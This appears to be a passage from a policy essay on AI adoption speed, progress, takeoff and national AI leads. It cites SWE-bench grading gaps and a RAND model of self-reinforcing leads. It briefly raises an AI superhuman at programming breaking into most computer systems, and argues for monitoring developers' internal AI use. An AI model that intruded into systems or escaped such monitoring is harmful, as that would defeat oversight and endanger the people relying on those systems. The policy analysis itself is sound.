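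He points to a gap between test scores and real work even in programming. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. Kapoor and colleagues likewise see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

If Reed is right, slow adoption would slow AI's progress as well as its effects. Hospitals, manufacturers and governments with records of how they work would have more power over developers than they realise. He also thinks developers might enter industries themselves to get the experience, much as Patel expects AGI to start its own companies.

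One objection to Reed's argument is that people learn new jobs without seeing millions of examples, so AI researchers might invent a method that lets AI do the same. Reed doubts that they could tell whether such a method worked without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This reply is less convincing than the rest of his argument, because developers could test the method on unfamiliar games, sciences and programming languages, or pay experts to set new problems. They also have years of experience from serving their existing customers.

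Reed's argument is also about superintelligence in every field, but an AI could be dangerous without that. One that was superhuman only at programming might be able to break into most computer systems. Reed suggests that policymakers may be paying too much attention to how developers use AI internally, but this possibility is a good reason to keep monitoring that use.

### When slow adoption is reassuring

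Wide use also gives people warning of what can go wrong. Suppose an AI has a dangerous fault that appears once in every million tasks. If customers give it ten million tasks a day, they will see the fault about ten times on the first day. If only the developer uses it, for 10,000 tasks a day, the fault will appear about once every hundred days, and outsiders may never hear of it.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the argument that a year during a slow takeoff is worth more than a year before it. During the takeoff, researchers could experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing what they would be like, so they might do most of the useful safety work then. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, people should concentrate on the hardest technical problems if takeoff will be fast, because the risks may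 never look more obvious than they do now. If takeoff will be slow, it makes more sense to build up governments' ability to respond, because the world will look very different before AGI arrives.

Whether slow adoption gives regulators extra time depends on how developers make progress. For example, only a tenth of hospitals and banks might use AI three years after AGI arrives. If developers need those customers' money and experience to improve AI, it would also have improved slowly, and a regulator could watch the first hospitals, correct mistakes and write rules for the rest.

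Slow adoption would be a cause for alarm if developers can make progress by themselves. The regulator would see the same few hospitals and the same unemployment rate, while a handful of companies might have AI far more capable than anything on sale. Voters would have little reason to demand action, and officials would have no experience of the systems they might soon have to control.

Power can also change hands long before the economy grows faster. By 1700, European empires ruled much of the Americas, but world economic growth did not accelerate sharply until the nineteenth century.

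Officials therefore need to know what is happening inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that forecasters who expect AGI to be far off should revise their assumptions if AI automates more than half of that research. The companies can best measure this, but each may be reluctant to publish results that could help competitors or attract regulators. The different impressions Google DeepMind gave in October and November also show why a common measure would help.

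Some company leaders want governments to prepare for the second case. Clark reproduces a statement whose supporters include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, another AI developer. It says that leading companies "could be close to automating AI research", that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that society may need "the option to buy time". Slow adoption would not provide that time if the research continued.

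### Could a lead become permanent?

The connection between use and progress also affects whether a country that gets ahead in AI will stay ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a RAND report, Sytsma models two groups of countries, a leader and a follower, that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The leader starts with an advantage lasting three months to two years. After that, rivals may copy its technology and catch up, or its lead may reinforce itself.

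One way for a lead to feed on itself is through use. Let β measure how much wider use improves a country's AI, and ρ how much better AI widens its use. Let f and g be the yearly rates at which leads in quality and in use would otherwise fade. If hardware is plentiful, the leader pulls further ahead when

β × ρ > f × g

If both leads would fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the gap widens. Slow adoption inside the leading country would keep ρ low and help the follower catch up.

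In practice, a shortage of hardware soon limits wider use, and the leader then has to spend its extra income on chips and data centres to keep widening its lead. A lead in AI quality can also grow without wider use if better AI speeds up AI research.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations. In about half, the leader's income became a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In about a fifth, the gap tended to close. Of the 2,024 that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 included AI that sped up its own improvement. Another 80 reached it mainly by spending extra income on hardware, and only two reached it through use and learning alone.

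These numbers depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not probabilities. He let the strength of AI's self-improvement vary from −0.3, where a lead in quality fades, to 0.5, where it grows, and made every value in between equally likely. About 62 per cent of cases were therefore positive by assumption. He also assumed that AI could fully replace human labour, and left out both alliances and accidents involving AI that people could not control.

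The results are more useful for comparing a follower's possible responses. Sytsma tested a package of measures, such as restricting the leader's access to advanced chips, starting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases where AI did not speed up its own improvement, but in only 12 per cent of cases where it did. Acting earlier helped, but the strongest measures still worked only about a quarter of the time when AI sped up its own improvement.

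Slow adoption would make it harder to act early. If the leader's firms were slow to use its best AI, the leader's income might take many years to reach five times the follower's, and its lead in AI development could be far larger by then. A government that waited for the lead to appear in economic statistics would be responding to AI that was already several years old.
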